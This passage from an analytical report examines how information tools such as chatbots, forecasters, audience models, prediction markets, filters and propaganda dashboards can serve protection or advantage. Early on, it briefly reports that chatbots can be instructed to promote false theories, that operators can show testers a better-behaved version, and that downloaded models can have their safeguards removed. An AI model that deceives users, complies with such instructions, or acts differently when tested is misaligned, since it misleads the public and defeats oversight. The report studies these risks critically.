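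Testers can find patterns that a single user can't, because they can hold a thousand conversations and count the results. One shopper can't tell whether a chatbot recommended a novel on its merits, but a tester could see that it recommends the same publisher's novels far too often. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) lists ten kinds of hidden aim that testers could start by looking for, including undisclosed product placement. Testing a model directly doesn't show what instructions a particular operator has added, so testers would need to examine each chatbot as the public uses it. Even then, an operator that recognized the testers could give them a better-behaved version.

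Testing what a model will agree to do avoids some of this difficulty. Anyone can instruct a model to promote a false theory and record how often it complies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this and found compliance rates from 21% to 97%. A low rate is reassuring whatever instructions the operator gives. But it protects users only if they know which model a chatbot runs on, and a dishonest operator will choose a model that complies.

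People who download a model and write its instructions themselves have no operator to worry about, but the model still keeps whatever its maker trained into it. Models small enough to run on a home computer also tend to be less accurate. In the British experiments, more than 30% of the claims from one such model, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), were inaccurate. Propagandists can download the same models and remove the safeguards.

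A user's own model may therefore be more useful for checking a chatbot's claims than for replacing the chatbot. In the conspiracy experiments, the same kind of model produced both the lies and the corrections, under different instructions. A user could paste a chatbot's claims into a private model, preferably one with web access, and ask it to look for errors and missing context. This would work best for people who already suspect something, which most of the eBook readers did not.

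## Which information tools lean toward gaining advantage?

A private model that predicts next month's wheat price gets most of its value from other traders not having the prediction, whereas one that checks a chatbot's claims protects its owner without taking anything from anyone else. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) similarly separates tools for collective epistemics, such as rhetoric highlighting, which are meant to reward honesty, from tools for strategic awareness, which are meant to help people make good decisions in their own interests.

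### Forecasts and scenarios

Suppose a furniture importer asks whether the port will have trouble this winter. In Forethought's design, forecasting software would first turn this into a question with a definite answer, such as whether the dockworkers will strike for at least a day before March 1. It would then look for similar past cases, and might find that 2 of the port's last 8 contract disputes, or 25%, led to a strike. After searching the news, it might raise the estimate to 40%. It would also explain how its question differs from the importer's.

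Forecasting software can learn from its mistakes, since events eventually show which predictions were right. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters.

Hedge funds already pay for such systems. In 2025 Bridgewater Associates, one of the largest, described its AIA Forecaster. Language models search the news and make several forecasts of the same event, another model reconciles them, and a statistical step corrects for the models' usual biases. On questions taken from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. Traders need that added accuracy because everyone can already see the price.

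A forecast passes the adoption test only in part. If only the importer knows about the 40%, it can book air freight while carriers still expect a quiet winter. If everyone knows, carriers raise their prices at once and the saving disappears. But a hospital that reads the same forecast can still stock up on supplies, and the port's managers may return to the negotiating table. So a published forecast loses most of its bargaining value and keeps its value as a warning. (If the talks succeed, the forecast will look wrong.)

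Scenario tools explore how events might unfold. Forethought describes hypothetical software that identifies the main actors, has a language model choose each one's moves, and uses another model as a referee. After hundreds of runs, it reports which decisions made the most difference. The importer's lawyers could rehearse an offer against a simulated union, and the union could rehearse against simulated lawyers. If both did, their advantages would mostly cancel, though one side might find a deal that both had missed. Scenarios are also harder to check than forecasts. A scenario about 2030 can't be tested until then, and a bias in the referee affects every run.

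### Analysis of open sources

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, means drawing conclusions from publicly available material. Forethought's automated version would keep a database on people and organizations, compare each news story with it, and summarize the likely motives. If a mining company says it has closed a site for maintenance, the software might find that the site's permit expires in May, that the company has stopped advertising jobs there, and that its finance director has sold shares. Finding these public facts by hand could take an analyst days. The summary would interest both a reporter and an investor betting that the company's shares will fall.

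The US government already buys a cruder kind of OSINT. Immigration and Customs Enforcement sought contractors to monitor social media.

Cheap analysis could narrow the gap between intelligence agencies and everyone else. Forethought thinks that if many people had similar analysis, it would also be harder to profit from other people's ignorance. But agencies and large companies can combine public data with their own private data, and organizations that expect software to read everything they publish will choose more carefully what to reveal. Forethought's best guess is that the tool would still do more good than harm, though it isn't confident.

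### Predicting how an audience will react

Audience modeling means predicting how a group will respond to a message before anyone sends it. Marketers have long done this with surveys and trial mailings. A newer method has language models answer as thousands of invented people whose ages, incomes and habits match those of the real group. In 2025 the consulting firm EY used software from the startup Aaru to simulate the wealthy investors it had surveyed for a wealth management report, and the simulated answers closely tracked the real ones.

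A sender can test fifty versions of a message in an afternoon and use the one that works best. The British persuasion experiments used a similar method to choose among drafts of chatbot replies.

Audience modeling does badly on the adoption test. A wealth manager who has it may win clients from one who doesn't. Once both have it, each ends up with about as many clients as before, and the clients face better-crafted sales pitches. The tool does have harmless uses. A flood agency might learn that people take "hundred-year flood" to mean they are safe for a century, and reword its warning. But the customers with the most money usually want to get people to buy or vote rather than to help them understand something.

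### The same pictures for treaties and targets

From 1960, American Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union. By September 1961, the pictures had helped convince American analysts that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, not the hundreds some officials had feared. The same pictures showed military planners the locations of airfields and launch sites to target.

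In their 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which mostly meant satellites, or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellites still had defensive value once both countries used them, because each government could be more confident in the treaty when both were watching. They also remained useful for choosing targets, which was less welcome because a map of an enemy's missile silos is most useful to whoever strikes first.

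Hardly anyone outside the American and Soviet governments saw the pictures their satellites took. In 1978 France proposed an international agency that would run satellites and share the results, but neither superpower backed it and nobody built it. Controlling access to such pictures is still a source of power. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplies commercial satellite pictures, although the satellites still worked.

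For most of these tools, who receives the results matters more than how the software produces them.

| Tool | If the owner keeps the results | If the owner publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The owner buys, sells or bargains before others adjust | Everyone can prepare |
| Open-source analysis | The owner spots a rival's weakness first | Readers can see through a misleading announcement |
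| Audience model | The owner sends whichever message works best | The audience learns which of its fears the sender was using |
| Satellite pictures | The owner chooses targets | Outsiders can check whether a country is keeping an agreement |

Publication isn't always protective. For example, a bank that owns a lot of oil could publish only forecasts that predict a rising price. For audience models, the right-hand column is mostly theoretical, because a company that paid to learn which message frightens people over 60 has no reason to tell them.

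Forethought calls its strategic tools "double-edged swords" that might empower bad actors "as much as or more than society at large". Its main worries about misuse are that the tools could help people plan schemes, some illegal, that benefit them at everyone else's expense, and that the richest users could outmaneuver or manipulate everyone else if spending more on computing keeps producing better foresight. Suppose a free forecaster were right 70% of the time and one costing $10,000 a question were right 85% of the time. Giving everyone the free version would improve public knowledge but still leave those who could pay for the better one with a large advantage.

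The paper proposes broad distribution as a remedy, but it predicts that the first users will mainly be governments and companies, because the tools take time and money to use well. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through forecasts in search results or open-source intelligence in news articles. That benefit would depend on organizations that often gain more by keeping what they learn to themselves.

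### Prediction markets

People who trade on private knowledge in a prediction market unintentionally reveal it. When a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 17 cents, someone who knows the event will happen can make 83 cents on each one, paid by the traders who bet against it. Buying the contracts pushes up the price, which everyone can see and use as a forecast.

Prediction markets often give the public a good forecast. They correctly forecast 78% of outcomes, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used market prices to measure what investors expect companies to earn. Analysts update their forecasts less often than markets do and may have conflicts of interest.

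*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, in which a skilled 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the price movement toward the right answer. The analysis flagged 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. Even if all of them belonged to the skilled group, they would make up less than 4% of it. That count doesn't measure how much each account moved prices, but it suggests that a market can probably be accurate without many insiders.

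Insiders can make large profits on prediction markets. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* describes the case against Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say that he opened a Polymarket account about a week before the raid, bet about $33,034 on outcomes such as Maduro losing power by the end of January, and made $409,881, or about $12 for every dollar he staked. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer disputes that the case belongs in New York, where his trial is due to start on December 7, 2026, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). In another case, a former White House teleprompter operator accused of betting on what President Trump would say in speeches agreed to a settlement, handing over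 more than $100,000 in profits and paying a $65,000 fine, Fortune (2026) reported.

Researchers suspect informed trading on prediction markets is common. Columbia University's Joshua Mitts and a co-author found more than 210,000 suspicious bets on Polymarket over two years, with a win rate of nearly 70% and total profits of about $143 million, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. Mitts says the problem's scope is "open for debate". In ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), long shots in military markets won 52% of the time, though long shots should usually lose.

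Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, calls insider betting on prediction markets ethically repulsive but argues that the best way to learn what will happen is to let the people who will make it happen bet on it. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, replies that ordinary traders leave when they keep losing to insiders, and the market then loses the accuracy it had gained.

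Timing also weakens Rose's argument. Insiders have reason to buy quietly, and nothing obliges them to buy early. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million from trades on the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied only a 17% chance of a strike, so anyone relying on the market had very little warning. In military cases, an earlier warning might be worse, because the target could also see the price and soldiers could die.

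Some traders make money by moving the price instead. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, settled its first case of this kind in July 2026, against the former congressman George Santos. The contract was on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) gives the sequence that the CFTC found:

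1. From February 12 he bought "Yes" contracts, which would pay if he attended.
2. On February 22 he asked his followers on X whether to wear a serious suit or a bedazzled one. The price of "Yes" jumped, and he sold everything at a profit.
3. The next day he called his trip a nightmare and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would be there, and it rose again.
4. About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying "No".
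5. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching from an airport television. "No" rose sharply, and he sold at a profit.

Insider-trading law didn't apply, because Santos owed nobody a duty to keep his own travel plans to himself. He gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban, without admitting wrongdoing. If only money were at risk, schemes like this would be profitable on average as long as regulators caught fewer than half of them. The exchange caught this one and investigated the trades itself before referring them to the CFTC (Foley & Lardner, 2026). Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reported that in September the agency warned exchanges about contracts on what a person will say or attend.

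Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed trades that randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets. The price changes faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more money and an outside source of probability estimates were harder to manipulate. Publishing good AI forecasts might therefore protect market prices as well as inform readers directly, because traders could check suspicious prices against the forecasts.

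Even software that looks for insiders has both defensive and strategic uses. *ForesightFlow* (2026) studies whether a program can detect informed trading while a market is still open. A regulator could use the signal to step in, and an outside trader could use it to copy the insider's bet.

### Selling reliability ratings to traders

Forethought's list of possible first customers for a reliability tracker includes finance companies that might trade on the tracker's ratings, although the tool looks as defensive as a highlighter.

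Forethought estimates that assessing one speaker's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. At $100 each, rating 500 large companies would cost $50,000, which is trivial for a hedge fund but a lot for volunteers. A fund would also check the ratings more carefully than most readers would, because it loses money when a rating is wrong.

But a fund would want to keep the ratings to itself. If it sold an exaggerating firm's shares, the price might fall slightly, but the firm's boss wouldn't know why and would have little reason to become more honest. Forethought also suggests public leaderboards of technology pundits as a starting point. These would use the same software, and would embarrass people who kept getting things wrong.

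A tracker's makers could try to earn money from funds and still inform the public by selling each rating to funds a week before publishing it. Companies would know that exposure was coming, but a fund would probably pay much more for ratings that never became public.

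## When does protection turn into a way of gaining advantage?

A reliability tracker stops informing the public when its makers sell the ratings privately. Operators of other tools can start using them to gain an advantage while still calling them protection, and often believing it. A government that shields its own public from false information can lie to other publics at less risk. Officials can use a filter meant for falsehoods to block true reports, and people who set out to answer foreign propaganda can end up producing propaganda themselves.

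### Missile shields and national firewalls

Nuclear strategists worked out decades ago how a purely defensive system can threaten other countries. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 warheads get through. It protects its owner much better if the owner attacks first and destroys 900 of the other side's warheads on the ground, because it can then stop all 100 that remain.

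In a joint statement in May 2025, the leaders of Russia and China criticized Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States had begun planning that year. They warned that Washington could attack their nuclear forces and then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike", according to Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*. Deaile, in *Missile Defense Reimagined*, finds the same worry in the work of Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, Cold War strategists who thought peace depended on each side knowing that the other could always hit back. They also worried that a rival might attack before a shield was finished, while its missiles could still get through.

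Their contemporary Herman Kahn disagreed. He thought a country that could limit the damage from a nuclear attack would make more credible threats and so deter attacks better. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, add that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, and that there is no sign Beijing wants the balance the argument depends on.

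The equivalent for information is a state that filters its own internet while running influence campaigns on foreign platforms. China blocks X and Facebook at home, yet *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes Chinese networks of fake accounts that have used Western platforms to discredit Hong Kong protesters, harass dissidents and try to sway Taiwanese elections. A targeted government can't easily respond in kind, because few people in mainland China would see the response. Control of domestic media works similarly. In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm, exposed financial dealings in Vladimir Putin's inner circle. Russian media covered the story in a way that favored Putin, and his popularity barely moved (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

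The effect of a defensive tool depends on what it blocks. Suppose a government gains 10 points by lying to a neighbor's public, and expects to lose 6 points to damaging truths and 2 points to lies when the neighbor retaliates.

| Shield at home | Retaliation that gets through | Net gain from lying abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Blocks three-quarters of everything foreign | 2 | 8 |
| Blocks three-quarters of falsehoods only | 6.5 | 3.5 |

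The firewall quadruples the gain from lying. A public that is good at spotting lies increases that gain much less, because true revelations still reach it. The missile-defense argument therefore applies far more to national firewalls than to Community Notes or citation checkers.

Even for firewalls, the comparison is limited. Unlike a missile strike, a propaganda campaign can't destroy the other side's means of retaliating, so neither side has much reason to rush. The victim can also retaliate in ways no filter stops, such as sanctions. Some outside information gets through firewalls too, and Just Security argues that authoritarian governments still fear it enough that democracies could make more use of it. Ohlberg suggests that Chinese firms may be less effective abroad because they designed their products for their home market. At home they can combine paid comments with censorship, which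 they generally can't do elsewhere.

So a firewall removes one of several deterrents, and a government can run campaigns abroad without a firewall. Unlike a missile shield, a firewall also harms the people behind it, because they know less than they otherwise would. Under this report's definition, it does not count as defensive even if the government never lies to foreigners.

### From filter to censor

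The same steps can protect people from false reports or keep true ones from them. Someone finds a report, judges it harmful, and stops others from seeing or repeating it. Whoever makes that judgment therefore decides whether the system is used to protect people or to keep the truth from them.

On March 4, 2022, eight days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces, with penalties of up to 15 years in prison. That month the journalist Maria Ponomarenko posted on Telegram about the Russian airstrike on a theater in Mariupol where civilians were sheltering. Russia's defense ministry denied the strike and blamed Ukrainian fighters. Amnesty International investigated and concluded that Russian forces had bombed the theater, but in February 2023 a Siberian court sentenced Ponomarenko to six years in prison for the post. In such cases,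 prosecutors have treated the ministry's statements as the standard of truth, even though the reports accuse the ministry.

False-news laws can protect people, since a false rumor during an epidemic can kill, but a general ban has fewer safeguards than laws against fraud and defamation. Fraud and defamation cases usually need an identifiable victim, and the accused can try to prove the statement true before an impartial judge. A general ban on false news requires no victim, so it depends entirely on the judge being impartial. Defenders of these laws can blame Russia's courts for the jailing of reporters who contradict the army, and point out that democracies punish fraud and defamation without doing the same. But courts that are independent when a legislature passes the law may not stay that way.

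The American version of this dispute concerned offices that tracked disinformation but had no power to ban anything, and nobody went to prison. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, set up in 2016, worked to expose foreign propaganda. The best-known university project was the Election Integrity Partnership, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington and others reported misleading posts about the 2020 election to social media companies. The companies labeled, removed or otherwise restricted about 35% of the links they received.

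Critics saw this as indirect censorship. The Republican congressman Jim Jordan spoke of a "censorship industrial complex" in which, he said, officials, nonprofits and platform staff together suppressed conservative voices. The critics' most telling example was a $100,000 grant from the Global Engagement Center to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group. The group also rated American news sites for advertisers, and most of the ten it rated riskiest were conservative. The State Department said the money had paid for work abroad. Even so, an office with a foreign mission had supported an organization whose ratings could cost American publishers income.

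Defenders saw these efforts as protection from foreign campaigns. Researchers could only report posts, and the companies took no action on about two-thirds of the reported links. Uren, who had dealt with the Global Engagement Center, thought it was rightly focused on foreign interference and noted that it had paid for studies of Chinese influence campaigns (*American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, 2026).

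In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that plaintiffs who accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms had no standing to sue. Klonick (2026) explains in *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* that they had failed to trace their injuries to specific government communications. The ruling weakened the claim of a censorship campaign but left open when official pressure becomes unconstitutional.

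In the United States, politics decided when protection had turned into a way of gaining advantage. Stanford cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands for documents, but denied closing it. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut that December when Congress let its authority lapse. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor, saying officials had used it to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". ThePrint reported that the FBI also dissolved its foreign influence task force that year.

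Uren argues that these closures left the detection of coordinated campaigns to private companies, some of which don't care. Taipei Times (2026) reports that global funding cuts also forced the Asia Fact Check Lab to close while fact-checkers in Taiwan were preparing for the 2028 election.

The critics were right that the label "disinformation" can spread from foreign campaigns to domestic opponents, and the grant shows how easily this happens. They had weaker evidence that officials were directing platforms to censor. Closing the offices also ended their work on foreign campaigns, which few people had objected to. Congress could have kept the offices but required them to publish every grant and every post they reported, and barred them from funding anyone who rates the domestic press.

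### From answering propaganda to writing it

GoLaxy, a spin-off of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, started with software that monitored public opinion. Ohlberg found that its early advertising used the 2008 scandal over contaminated infant formula as an example. Such software could warn parents when complaints about baby milk surge, but GoLaxy sold it to governments and companies as a way to manage public anger.

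In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made public 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, which a colleague of Goldstein's had found online. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes an analysis of the documents by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GoLaxy's staff presented their four-stage "Intelligent Propaganda System" as a response to information operations led by the West.

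1. Follow political news and the mood of major accounts across platforms.
2. Identify the people who matter. In Hong Kong, the company claimed to have picked out about 3,000 key participants and more than 100 opinion leaders from 180,000 Twitter accounts.
3. Use AI to write material in different styles for different audiences.
4. Post it through hundreds of fake accounts controlled from one dashboard.

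Someone defending Hong Kong from a foreign campaign might do much the same things as in the first two stages, but the last two are covert persuasion. Goldstein and Benson describe the result in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). When Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy used fake profiles to "correct" what it considered lies and misconceptions about the law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, the company no longer claimed to be correcting anything and recommended using bots to widen the divisions between Taiwan's parties.

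GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or provided technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Parts of its website disappeared after reporters contacted the company, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Some of the documents are sales pitches, so they are better evidence of the company's aims than of its results. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four accounts to GoLaxy, and GoLaxy's staff admitted that they had trouble building convincing fake accounts in large numbers.

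The United States has run a covert campaign with a similar justification. In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake accounts, many posing as Filipinos, to spread doubts about China's Covid vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 of them on X. Officials saw the campaign as an answer to China's growing influence and to Chinese suggestions that Americans had brought the virus to Wuhan. Evidence about where the virus came from would have been an honest answer to that accusation, but the campaign instead discouraged people who had no part in the dispute from taking a vaccine. Journalists exposed it through truthful reporting of a kind that a firewall would block but a citation checker would not.

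American policy moved further in this direction in 2026. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'* (Satter, 2026) reports that a March cable from Rubio told diplomats to counter "anti-American propaganda" in coordination with the military's psychological operations units, and to use Community Notes. The cable defined propaganda partly as messaging that seeks to "shift blame to the United States" (Common Dreams, 2026). Because that definition depends on whom a message hurts, an accurate report could meet it. The cable also told embassies to recruit local influencers so that messages funded by Washington would seem to come from the community.

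The cable's supporters have a serious argument. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026) presents the cable as a response to covert influence by countries such as Russia and China. If nobody answers a lie, its audience hears only the lie, and people may dismiss a true answer because it came from an American embassy. But hiding the sponsor leaves readers worse informed about who is speaking, even when every sentence is true. Uren points to a better way of reaching such audiences, through broadcasters like Voice of America that Washington funds but runs at arm's length, though the administration has cut their funding.

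Each side can cite the other's conduct to justify its own. GoLaxy pointed to Western operations, while American strategists pointed to rivals' propaganda and called for "offensive cognitive warfare" in the Information Professionals Association's *America is Being Out-Gunned in Cognitive Warfare* (2025). This is Jervis's security dilemma with messages in place of weapons. An embassy avoids the dilemma when it posts a correction under its own name and includes its evidence, because anyone can see what it is doing. If it leaves out either the name or the evidence, it contributes to the dilemma.

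### Why the same measure can steady one state and damage another

Calling a measure protective also raises the question of what kind of state it protects. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier treated a country as an information system and asked what its people need to agree on for it to work. They distinguished common political knowledge, which people broadly agree about, from contested political knowledge, which people disagree about, and argued that autocracies and democracies need nearly opposite mixtures of the two.

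| | Stable autocracy | Stable democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who will be in charge in the long run? | Common knowledge | Contested, since the next election may change it |
| Who are the political groups, how much support do they have, and who might join forces? | Contested, so opponents can't find one another | Common knowledge, so voters can choose and parties can bargain |

Tunisia before the Arab Spring shows why an autocracy needs the second kind of uncertainty. The government required everyone to support it in public, so people who hated it couldn't tell how many others felt the same. Facebook let them find out, and when an incident set off a protest, they quickly organized mass demonstrations. Farrell and Schneier (2018) make the general point in *Information Attacks on Democracies* that open communication can turn contested knowledge that props up an autocracy into common knowledge that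 undermines it.

Flooding public debate with fake voices makes it hard to tell who is real. In Russia, people who can't tell genuine parties from the Kremlin's puppets struggle to organize, which helps the regime. In a democracy, the same confusion makes people doubt whether opponents are real, whether officials counted the votes and whether argument is worthwhile. A campaign can therefore do damage without persuading anyone of a particular view. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) describes Chinese-controlled bots that are used less to promote a single pro-China story than to set Taiwanese people against their government.

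Under this theory, a bridging algorithm helps a democracy by showing where opposing groups agree. An autocrat would see the same algorithm as a map of a possible coalition, and would have reason to call it a foreign attack. Warnings about fakes can also cause the same kind of harm as flooding. If a platform constantly warns users that the accounts they meet may be bots, and most of the warnings are wrong, it makes people doubt which of their fellow citizens are real.

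Farrell and Schneier recommend strengthening public confidence in democratic institutions and treating domestic attacks on common knowledge as seriously as foreign ones. The second recommendation is risky because citizens sometimes have good reason to doubt a census or an election count, and a government could describe their complaints as attacks on common knowledge. *The Challenges Taiwan Faces in Cognitive Warfare* notes that accusations of cognitive warfare can also be used strategically, to justify policies against the accused country. Farrell and Schneier's theory explains well why distrust spreads so easily, but it gives no way to distinguish sabotage from honest doubt. Without one, confidence in an institution is worth defending only if people remain free to check whether the institution deserves it.

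### Are tools neutral?

Swope and Dalton write that whether any weapon is defensive or offensive depends mainly on how people use it. Many people say the same about software. The evidence on chatbots supports them, since the same model talked people out of conspiracy theories or into them, depending on its instructions. This also explains how a new owner can turn a tool to the opposite purpose overnight without editing the code.

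Users' intentions alone don't explain why some tools attract much more abuse than others. Suppose 1,000 people use a highlighter in their own browsers, another 1,000 use a dashboard that controls fake accounts, and 100 people in each group want to deceive others. The highlighter changes only what its own user sees, so those 100 can't use it to deceive anyone else. With the dashboard, each of the 100 runs 200 accounts that reach 50 people apiece, and together they reach a million people. In practice, the dashboard group would include more dishonest people, because someone with an honest message rarely needs 200 false names.

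Buterin's *d/acc* calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good guys are in charge. Missile defense offers a parallel. Panda (2026), in *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, argues that a shield over the whole United States would make nuclear war more likely. Interceptors around only a few targets, such as early-warning radars and submarine ports, would be much less destabilizing, because they would help American forces survive an attack without threatening other countries' ability to retaliate.

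Users decide whether to attempt harm, but a tool's design affects how far they get and therefore how many people think it worth trying. Identifying who used a tool to do damage explains that case, while understanding how the tool works helps predict the next one. The benefits of a good design last only until somebody changes it, so control over the design matters as much as the design itself.

### Design choices that keep a tool protective

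1. User control means that readers choose a filter and can switch it off. A national firewall fails this test, while Bluesky passes it for the outside labeling services that its users can add or drop. The cost is that some people will choose a filter that flatters their own side.
2. Open rules mean that operators publish their criteria and a record of their decisions. A public log of every post that American researchers reported to platforms would have given critics and defenders the same facts to argue about. Openness isn't enough alone, because Russia's false-news law is a public document.
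3. Appeal means that people can challenge a decision before someone who didn't make it and doesn't depend on whoever did. It is affordable only if the tool is fairly accurate. In the earlier example, a detector wrongly flagged 49,500 honest posts out of a million. If one author in ten appealed and each case took five minutes, reviewers would need about 412 hours, or ten people working for a week.
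4. No single owner means that no person or company can change the rules alone. Klonick describes what happened at Twitter, where Elon Musk's purchase removed the public shareholders and the board that had constrained its managers. X now belongs to SpaceX, a defense contractor, so the cable directed diplomats to a tool owned by one of their own government's suppliers. Shared control has drawbacks too, since it slows decisions in an emergency and can leave nobody responsible for paying the bills.

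These choices suit filters, labels and ratings. They do little about covert counter-messaging, because a fake account gives its readers no settings to change and no decision to appeal. The protective choice there is to identify the sender. A government that has to sign its messages can still mislead people, but they can consider its interests when judging what it says.
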